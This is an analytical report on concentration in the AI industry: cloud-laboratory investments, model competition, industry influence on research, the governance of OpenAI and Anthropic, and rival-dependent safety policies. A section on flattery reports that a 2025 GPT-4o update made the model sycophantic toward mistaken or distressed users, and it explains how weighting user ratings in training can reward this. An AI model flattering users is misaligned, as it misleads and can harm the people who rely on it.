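In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The Commission had used its legal power to demand internal documents, so the staff saw contracts that outside analysts could not. They found that the cloud companies had received equity in the laboratories or a share of their revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The laboratories had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The laboratories received cheaper compute, and the investors gained access to technical and financial information that competitors lacked.

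The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for laboratories to change suppliers and for other developers to obtain compute and engineers. They did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law. Sharma (2026) goes further in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, arguing that the deals tie promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace.

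If a cloud company pays $10 billion for a tenth of a laboratory, and the laboratory promises to spend $8 billion on the company's servers over four years, the cloud company can record $2 billion a year in sales. If new investors later value the laboratory at twice as much, the cloud company can also record a $10 billion profit without receiving any cash. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in this way in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sharma, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded similar gains of about $28.7 billion.

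But laboratories also have paying customers, so calling these deals circular can be misleading. Bloomberg Opinion reports that Anthropic told investors its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the money Anthropic pays Amazon for compute comes from the banks and software companies that use its models. The deals are most worrying when a laboratory could not pay its cloud bills without further investment from the same suppliers.

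Since the FTC's report, the laboratories have become less dependent on any one cloud company:

- In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts.
- In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft.
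- In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which enlarged its contract with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years.

SpaceX also rents compute to Anthropic and Google, even though it develops models that compete with theirs.

A laboratory with several suppliers can make them compete for its business, but only for compute it hasn't already promised to buy. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion article, reports that Anthropic disclosed $657 billion of infrastructure deals when it applied to sell shares to the public. It cannot cancel $498 billion of them, even if it never uses the compute. That is more than seven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can probably afford this if it keeps growing quickly, but the contracts would make it hard to cut costs if it doesn't.

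The new deals also give Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose an investor owns a tenth of each company, and one cuts its prices and takes $1 billion of profit from the other. The investor gains $100 million on one stake and loses $100 million on the other, so it has no financial reason to want the price cut. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a stake in a rival's success makes a race safer, but it may also mean weaker competition for customers.

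The HHI treats partly owned companies as independent. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic and supplies much of its compute. Counting the two as one company raises the index for compute used by the five laboratories from about 2,220 to 3,220. The right figure lies between these, because the companies are connected but Google does not control Anthropic. Where it lies depends on voting rights, information rights and terms of supply, most of which are in private contracts.

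Official inquiries have so far left the partnerships in place. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. Sharma mentions reports that the FTC is examining Microsoft's AI and cloud business.

Critics often overlook that the partnerships may have increased the number of frontier developers, since few other investors could have supplied so much capital. Google, for instance, has helped finance a competitor to its own Gemini models. But cross-investment can also make each laboratory less independent.

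### Competition among models

Frequent turnover among the leading models is the strongest evidence against a settled monopoly. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and 453 active models, up from 22. It also identified the best model available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with at least one model in this group rose from 2 to 8. Most models stayed in it for only a few months, and both large technology companies and newer laboratories lost their places.

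Prices have also fallen, by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026 on the OECD's price index, which adjusts for improvements in quality. But the cost of a task can rise even as the price of a token falls, because AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, use far more tokens than chatbots. If tokens become 80 per cent cheaper and a task needs 20 times as many, the task costs four times as much.

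Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, expects the price cuts to continue. In *Why things will eventually fall apart*, he argues that the developers are building much the same technology from much the same data, so none of them can take 90 per cent of the market, as Google did in web search, or charge monopoly prices. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* also describes fierce competition, with discounts of up to 75 per cent in the summer of 2026, but interprets it as a bet that the survivors will later dominate.

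Open-weight models make it harder for a developer that outlasts its competitors to raise prices later. Epoch's researchers estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A developer that charged too much for capabilities a few months old would therefore soon compete with open-weight models that customers could run themselves. However, the estimate is based on benchmarks, and businesses may also care about reliability, security and technical support.

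Cheaper models do much less to weaken the companies that own the computers. Bloomberg Opinion points out that Microsoft, Google and Amazon can profit whether a business chooses Claude, ChatGPT or an open-weight model from China, because they can rent out the compute to run any of them. Competition between developers may even strengthen the cloud companies by increasing AI use. This is why the OECD finds signs of healthy competition in models but expects growing risks to competition in the AI supply chain as a whole.

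A high share matters less if it doesn't last. A laboratory with 40 per cent of business spending could lose it within a year if customers can switch by changing a few lines of code. A cloud company with a 26 per cent share may have more lasting power over a bank that has spent ten years moving its records there. But cloud shares also change: Amazon's fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Google's rose by three. SpaceX entered the top ten in the year it began selling cloud services, though few other newcomers could have paid for the necessary data centres.

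Developers can also prolong a brief technical lead by choosing who gets access. Anthropic initially released its Mythos models only to selected companies, citing cybersecurity risks. The OECD warns that such early partnerships can create switching costs and give established companies an unfair advantage. Restricting access for safety can therefore increase concentration, even when the developer's reasons are sincere.

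### What a crash might do to concentration

Competition that depends on investors' money may end when that money runs out. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a collapse like those of the railway age could let dominant companies take over their rivals unless regulators act first.

The railways offer some support for this. After the panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of America's railway track went bankrupt. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of them into larger systems, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track.

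AI companies differ in their ability to survive a similar shock. A laboratory that sells only AI has few other profits to fall back on, unlike the largest cloud companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that these companies can absorb short-term losses and are best placed to gain in the long run. Neoclouds look more fragile. The economist Dean Baker, cited by Common Dreams, reported that CoreWeave was paying 16 per cent interest on long-term debt. Synergy's chief analyst expects newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

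But the largest companies would not be safe either. Krugman's *After the Bubble Bursts* reports that their shares had fallen 27 per cent from their peak by November 2026. They would lose money on their stakes in the laboratories and lose the laboratories as customers. A cloud company with half-empty data centres might not want to buy a business that trains expensive models.

A crash could also help newcomers. Marciniak notes that infrastructure from the internet and telecommunications boom of the late 1990s stayed useful after share prices fell. If bankrupt companies sold their chips cheaply, universities and small developers might afford compute that is now too expensive for them. That would depend on who bought the chips and how soon, since AI chips lose value much faster than railway track or optical fibre.

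The effect of a crash would also depend heavily on how authorities treated rescues. American merger law can allow a company to buy a failing competitor if no other available buyer would harm competition less. The few companies with enough cash to rescue a frontier laboratory might already supply its compute and own some of its shares.

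## Publication and staffing records on how industry money changed AI research

A few companies own most of the world's compute, which gives them the means to steer AI research. To find out whether they have done so, scholars study records of who writes papers, who pays for them and where researchers take jobs. These records show clearly that companies build nearly all of the largest models and that research has shifted towards the methods those companies use. The records are much weaker evidence that the companies' money caused the shift.

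### How to measure industry's influence

Bibliometric studies, which analyse publications statistically, usually start with authors' employers. A study may count a paper as industry research if even one author works for a company, or divide the credit among the authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the first method credits OpenAI with one paper and the second with half a paper. Neither method identifies company funding for a professor's work, so some researchers also check papers' funding statements.

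Citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, are the usual measure of influence, but a rough one. An academic who cites a company's free software may have chosen her topic years before she used it.

Industry's share of AI research depends on whether one counts publications or notable models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, companies produced 11.5 per cent of AI publications in 2024 but about 92 per cent of notable AI models in 2025.

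### People and compute

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) repeats a finding by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson that 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI go straight into industry. The figure is for 2020 graduates of North American universities, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Companies' hiring of AI professors also rose eightfold from 2006, much faster than the number of computer science professors grew.

The rise in industry's share of new AI PhDs doesn't by itself mean that universities employ fewer AI researchers. For example, if universities hire 60 new PhDs every year and the rest join industry, industry's share rises from 25 to 70 per cent when the number of graduates grows from 80 to 200. Universities lose researchers more directly when professors leave.

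The gap in compute is easier to see. In 2021, industry's image-recognition models had on average 29 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as those from universities. Industry's share of the ten largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Canadian academics' demand for graphics processors on their national research platform grew 25-fold from 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of it. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) likewise reports that industry carried out almost all of the training runs that used the most compute.

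On 20 standard AI tests, companies also had the best model, alone or with a university, 62 per cent of the time before 2017 and 91 per cent of the time from 2020 to about 2022.

Little has changed since. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, companies built 87 alone and five with universities, while universities built one alone. Epoch AI chose the models partly for advancing the state of the art, which favours developers with a lot of compute. But good results do not depend only on money. OLMo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its training data was carefully selected.

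Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns that concentrating the best models in a few companies could reduce competition in research as well as harm consumers. The effect on research depends on whether the companies all study the same things.

### Whether research has narrowed

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) searched 1.84 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) for those on AI. They sorted the AI papers into several hundred topics with an algorithm that groups words often found together.

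One measure of diversity was the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, applied to topics instead of firms, so a higher figure means less diverse research. Other measures took into account how different the topics were, since three ways of recognising images are less diverse than image recognition, logic and robotics.

On most of these measures, diversity rose sharply after 2012, as deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large datasets) spread, then stagnated from 2017. Samples of papers involving companies were less diverse than samples of other papers on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about advertising, recommendation systems and chips for deep learning, and less about medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

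The difference was less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published. Only five of their 18 estimates of the gap between companies and other organisations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, though all five suggested that companies' research was narrower. Some of the organisations with the narrowest research were universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

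The 15 most active companies took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, and in slightly under a fifth in early 2020, so they can't have caused the stagnation simply by writing more of the papers. If they narrowed the field, they did it mainly by influencing other people. Papers involving companies did receive about twice as many citations as the rest. The estimated ratio is 2.5 after adjusting for a paper's age and number of institutions, and 2.1 after also adjusting for topic, so the popularity of companies' topics explains only a small part of their advantage.

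The field has since turned towards language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked topics at five leading venues from 2017 to 2025 and found that their order of importance changed suddenly after 2022. At ACL, a conference on language processing, the number of papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025, while many older topics stopped growing. But new specialities appeared within language-model research, such as systems that look up documents before answering. Whether research has narrowed depends on whether language models are counted as one topic or many.

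Word choice can also distort these measures. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that physics and mathematics were about as diverse as before 2022, while computer science was converging on deep learning and generative AI. Much of the apparent narrowing in health and life sciences disappeared after 105 stock phrases were removed.

In software engineering research, companies shifted towards language models without taking part in a larger share of papers overall. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) examined the research papers at the field's main conference. Companies took part in 20.5 per cent of them before language models arrived. Afterwards, they took part in 23.4 per cent of papers on language models and 16.9 per cent of the others, which works out at 19.3 per cent overall.

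### Values in influential papers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 of the most-cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It recorded every quality that the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 papers and efficiency in 84. None mentioned justice or autonomy, 68 did not mention any societal need, and 98 did not mention any possible harm.

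The share of papers with at least one company author rose from 24 per cent in 2008–09 to 55 per cent in 2018–19. The share with a company author, company funding or both rose from 45 to 79 per cent. A study based only on authors' employers would have missed the company ties of about a quarter of the later papers.

Birhane and colleagues did not test whether papers with company ties expressed different values from the rest, or whether values changed as companies became more involved. A paper proving that an algorithm runs quickly might leave out social needs and harms regardless of who funded it. Identifying values also required judgement, and pairs of readers agreed only moderately about which values a paper contained, though they agreed more about whether it mentioned social needs or harms.

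The count of 98 papers that don't mention harm also no longer describes the field, because NeurIPS began requiring broader impact statements in 2020. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended this kind of analysis to other parts of computer science, but left the connection between values and funding to future work.

### What company safety research covers

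In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers dated January 2020 to March 2025 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability. Such research made up 16 per cent of the companies' output and 12 per cent of the universities'.

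The companies' most influential safety research focused on models before release, covering alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and testing. Research on bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and found them in about 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. Only four papers in their database dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies use to block harmful requests and answers.

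Dividing their counts by each group's total output shows that the companies did not neglect every risk equally.

| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |

Companies published on accuracy at twice the rate of universities, but on misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate. This fits the argument that pressure from buyers makes AI more reliable for those buyers but does less for other people. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact, but the victims of a disinformation campaign may never have bought anything from the developer. However, the company figures are based on small numbers of papers, such as nine on medicine.

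The search also missed some relevant work. Its medical terms were words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only patients. It also excluded system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, although some of them discuss persuasion. On the other hand, the sample included several universities whose research Klinger and colleagues found unusually narrow, so the gap between companies and universities in general may be wider.

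Company papers received an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. A few highly cited papers account for much of this difference. The data omit an OpenAI alignment paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's citation total by almost three-quarters.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps both to commercial incentives and to a belief that the worst dangers will come from future, more autonomous AI. A laboratory with no interest in profit could hold that belief and neglect the same present-day harms. The move away from social questions also extends beyond companies. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, found that bias and fairness became less prominent across the field after mid-2023.

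### What laboratories have stopped publishing

Published papers are a poorer guide to company research than they used to be. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies generally published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons, but its staff had also taken on developing Google's Gemini models, which may have left them less time to write papers.

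Developers now disclose less about their models. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 models and made it open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, amount of training data or length of training for several of their largest models. A commentary from Fudan University reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' disclosures, fell from 58 to 40.

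Companies may also suppress research that reflects badly on their products. Klinger and colleagues cite Google's opposition to a paper on the risks of large language models. Afterward, two of the company's leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs. Google said Gebru had resigned.

Industry wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six of those of 2024. These counts understate industry's influence because they leave out papers that companies wrote with universities. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers when joint work is included. A company can also influence research through a model that thousands of academics use, even if it never publishes how the model works.

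### Whether the money caused the change

Companies may have invested in deep learning because it worked, and academics may then have adopted it for the same reason rather than for money. A student who wants to build a good translation system has reason to use a language model even if no company has ever paid her. Luck may have helped too, because deep learning happened to run well on chips developed for video games. Research diversity also rose between 2012 and 2017, when company research was already gaining influence, so industry's involvement doesn't always narrow a field.

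Private money may also pay for research that would not otherwise exist. In 2021, American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion, though presumably much of that went to things other than research. If companies add new work on language models, other topics make up a smaller share of research even if no researchers leave them.

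A better test would compare similar researchers who did and did not receive company money. Suppose a company ranks applicants for its grants and funds the top 50. Research groups just above and just below the cut-off should be similar. Before the decision, each group publishes 10 papers a year, three of them on language models. A few years later, the groups that narrowly missed funding still publish 10 a year, but five are on language models. The funded groups publish 20, including 12 on language models.

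In this example, language models would have grown from 30 to 50 per cent of the groups' research without the grants, and the grants added another ten percentage points. The grants would have narrowed the mix of research but increased the amount of work on other subjects, since the funded groups publish eight papers on those subjects and the unfunded groups publish five.

Even this test would miss some of the money's influence. If a striking result from a company laboratory led the unfunded groups to turn to language models, the comparison would count their change of topic as independent of company money, although the company had paid for that result. To detect this wider effect, researchers would need to compare whole fields or regions that companies entered at different times.

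None of the studies by Klinger, Birhane, Strauss and their colleagues makes such a comparison. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and suggest tracking researchers who move from universities to companies. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds less collaboration between universities and companies than expected, but does not determine whether the two are diverging in the topics they study.

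*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) identifies papers that large technology companies funded and finds that they receive more citations, are more insular in what they cite, and favour recent work. But companies may choose to fund researchers who already work this way. Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group, but the companies hold the lists of their names.

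## Company documents on how investors and rivals changed what laboratories built

Publication records show what researchers worked on, but seldom why. Charters, contracts, emails and share prospectuses sometimes give a reason in the decision-makers' own words. A diary disclosed under court order is better evidence of motive than a company's blog post. Even a contract that states no motive shows what an investor could demand.

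### OpenAI's change from charity to company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, announced that they would develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Only the board had authority over the organization, although donors could stop giving. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but by OpenAI's later account, Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.

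By 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mainly for compute, and they discussed starting a for-profit company. OpenAI says Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive, and that the others refused to give one person so much control. Musk left the board in February 2018. In an email that December, he told them that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

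OpenAI published that email in 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its original purpose, and chose emails that helped its case. The lawsuit later made public documents that OpenAI would not have chosen. In late 2017, Brockman wrote in his diary that if the founders said they were committed to the non-profit and then switched to a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie". He also wrote that making money for themselves sounded attractive. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary out of context. The entries suggest that the need for compute was a real motive but not the only one.

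In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company controlled by its non-profit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. If a $10 million stake earned $3 billion, for instance, the investor would receive $1 billion and the non-profit $2 billion. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and about $13 billion in all by 2023, but it had no vote on the board.

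On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid" with it. Neither Microsoft nor the staff could legally overrule the decision, but Microsoft offered to hire anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

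The evidence is mixed for the common description of this as a victory of profit over safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The crisis is much better evidence about power than about motive. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not run a laboratory without staff or compute. The employees won because OpenAI needed them, which is the kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken.

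OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that investors providing capital at the scale it needed wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning a simpler company. According to press reports, contracts allowed investors who had provided $6.6 billion that October to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, committed $40 billion in March 2025 but could halve that amount if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

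OpenAI at first planned to free the company from the non-profit's control. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. When OpenAI recapitalised in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Investors received ordinary shares, and their returns were no longer capped. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, compared with Microsoft's 27 per cent.

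The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, whatever the size of its stake. Its safety committee can also stop a release, and the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions. These formal powers are considerable, but nearly all of the same people sat on both boards at first, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been overruling their own decisions.

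Under the earlier contract, OpenAI's board could have ended some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The October agreement also protected Microsoft by requiring an independent panel of experts to confirm any such declaration.

OpenAI still needs more capital. In the autumn of 2026 it was seeking funds at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Sources told Reuters that it was hurrying to sign up investors before Anthropic went public. It had also cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts were possible. If OpenAI's structure makes a public share sale difficult, an expert quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify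 the 2025 agreement.

### Anthropic's trust and share sale

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. In November 2026, Anthropic first sold shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for that sale, sets out five classes of shares.

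| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

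*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that any four of the founders can decide how the Class F share votes. The four would win even if every Class A holder outside the founding group opposed them. Together, the founders own only about 10 per cent of the company. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the exceptions. If the founders have no majority for either side, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. The share disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days.

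NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly but can replace the directors who could. Before the share sale, a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement, a power Fortune calls a "kill switch". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. He also considers it a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. Its four current trustees are a global health leader, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

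The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which frees it from some requirements for independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. No public dispute has shown whether the trust could prevail against the founders. If the trust tried to remove Dario Amodei, it might face the same threat of mass resignations that OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

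Investors did not seem to mind having so little control. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range, and raised more than $107 billion, including a private sale to technology companies. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim that large investors insist on a conventional structure. Investors may care much more about an uncapped share of profits, which Class A offers, than about votes.

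Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic without votes because it depends on them for compute and money. Nolan (2026) reports that Google promised up to $40 billion more in April 2026, with $30 billion of that dependent on milestones. Anthropic also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could favour their own competing models when setting prices or allocating computing capacity, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

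Anthropic's total commitments for compute and other infrastructure had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a year of sales at that rate would not quite cover the amount due, even before salaries and other costs.

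Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). The share sale added roughly $105 billion before fees, excluding the shares that the founders sold for themselves. Together, these total $237 billion, about half of the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to spend under these commitments by the end of 2030. The rest must come from customers or new investors.

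These contracts make a slowdown expensive. The payments due in the first year average about $5.9 billion a month, and Anthropic would still owe most of that if it delayed a new model. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, $5 billion of short-term compute has already pushed the company from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

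Nearly a third of Anthropic's prospectus describes risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that one is that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that safety might not keep up.

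A long list of risks in a prospectus is weak evidence of what managers expect, because American investors can sue over dangers it leaves out. Statements about strategy are more revealing. Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, Anthropic has cited competition as a reason to pursue one of the capabilities that it warns may advance faster than its safeguards.

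### Flattery and advertising

A developer that needs revenue has reason to build a product that people enjoy using. This went wrong at OpenAI when an update released on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them even when they were mistaken or distressed. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Developers train chatbots partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to produce answers that score well. In an unusually detailed explanation, OpenAI said that for this update it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

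Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, an honest answer gets a main score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.4, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If they count for 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Once user ratings count for enough, training will favour flattery even if nobody decided to build a model that flatters.

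Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision. The admission is fairly credible because it was embarrassing, but it is incomplete, since OpenAI did not discuss whether competition had affected the decision.

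The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the version OpenAI chose had done well in trials because users were more likely to return to it daily. It also reported that the head of ChatGPT had told staff in October that they faced more competitive pressure than ever before, and had set a target for more daily users. This shows that OpenAI watched engagement closely and felt pressure from rivals. But the message to staff came six months after the faulty update, so it can't establish what caused the decision in April.

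User complaints helped get the April update withdrawn within days. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether that August, many users protested that they missed its warmth, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. A developer with no competitors might have ignored both sets of complaints.

Anthropic also relies on individual users, though for a different reason. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that the company calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in its prospectus, because people who like Claude at home may persuade their employers to buy it. Anthropic also admits in the prospectus that regular use may affect mental health and cognitive development in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

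Advertising shows more clearly how the need for money can change a product. In 2024, Altman called advertising a last resort for OpenAI and said combining it with AI was uniquely unsettling to him. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT among Americans on the free version or the cheapest subscription. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations. OpenAI had a financial reason to change course, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing and each of their requests costs the company money.

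Competition had delayed the advertisements. After Google released a strong model in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to set aside advertising and several other projects until they had improved ChatGPT, according to press reports of his memo. Rivalry can therefore protect users when a developer fears losing them. Anthropic mocked chatbot advertisements during the 2026 Super Bowl and promised to keep them out of Claude.

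OpenAI and Anthropic share several large investors, so ownership does not explain why they differ on advertising. The source of their revenue seems to matter more for this decision. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and programmers, who pay for what they use, while OpenAI has far more free users to support.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that the company would stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

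By 2025, OpenAI had added a provision to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allowing it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote to its own policy in 2024.

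The reasoning behind such clauses is that releasing an unsafe model adds little risk if a rival has already released one that is equally unsafe. Suppose the first model creates a 5 per cent chance of a disaster and the second would raise it to 6 per cent. The second developer can say that it adds only one percentage point, and that it would lose customers and influence by refusing to release. But if a third and fourth developer reason in the same way, each small addition makes the next easier to justify. A policy clause shows only that managers planned for a less careful rival, and there is no public record of OpenAI using its exception.

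On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its safety measures. The commitment had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it had a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe was serious, but it would not necessarily stop while competitors continued. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety.

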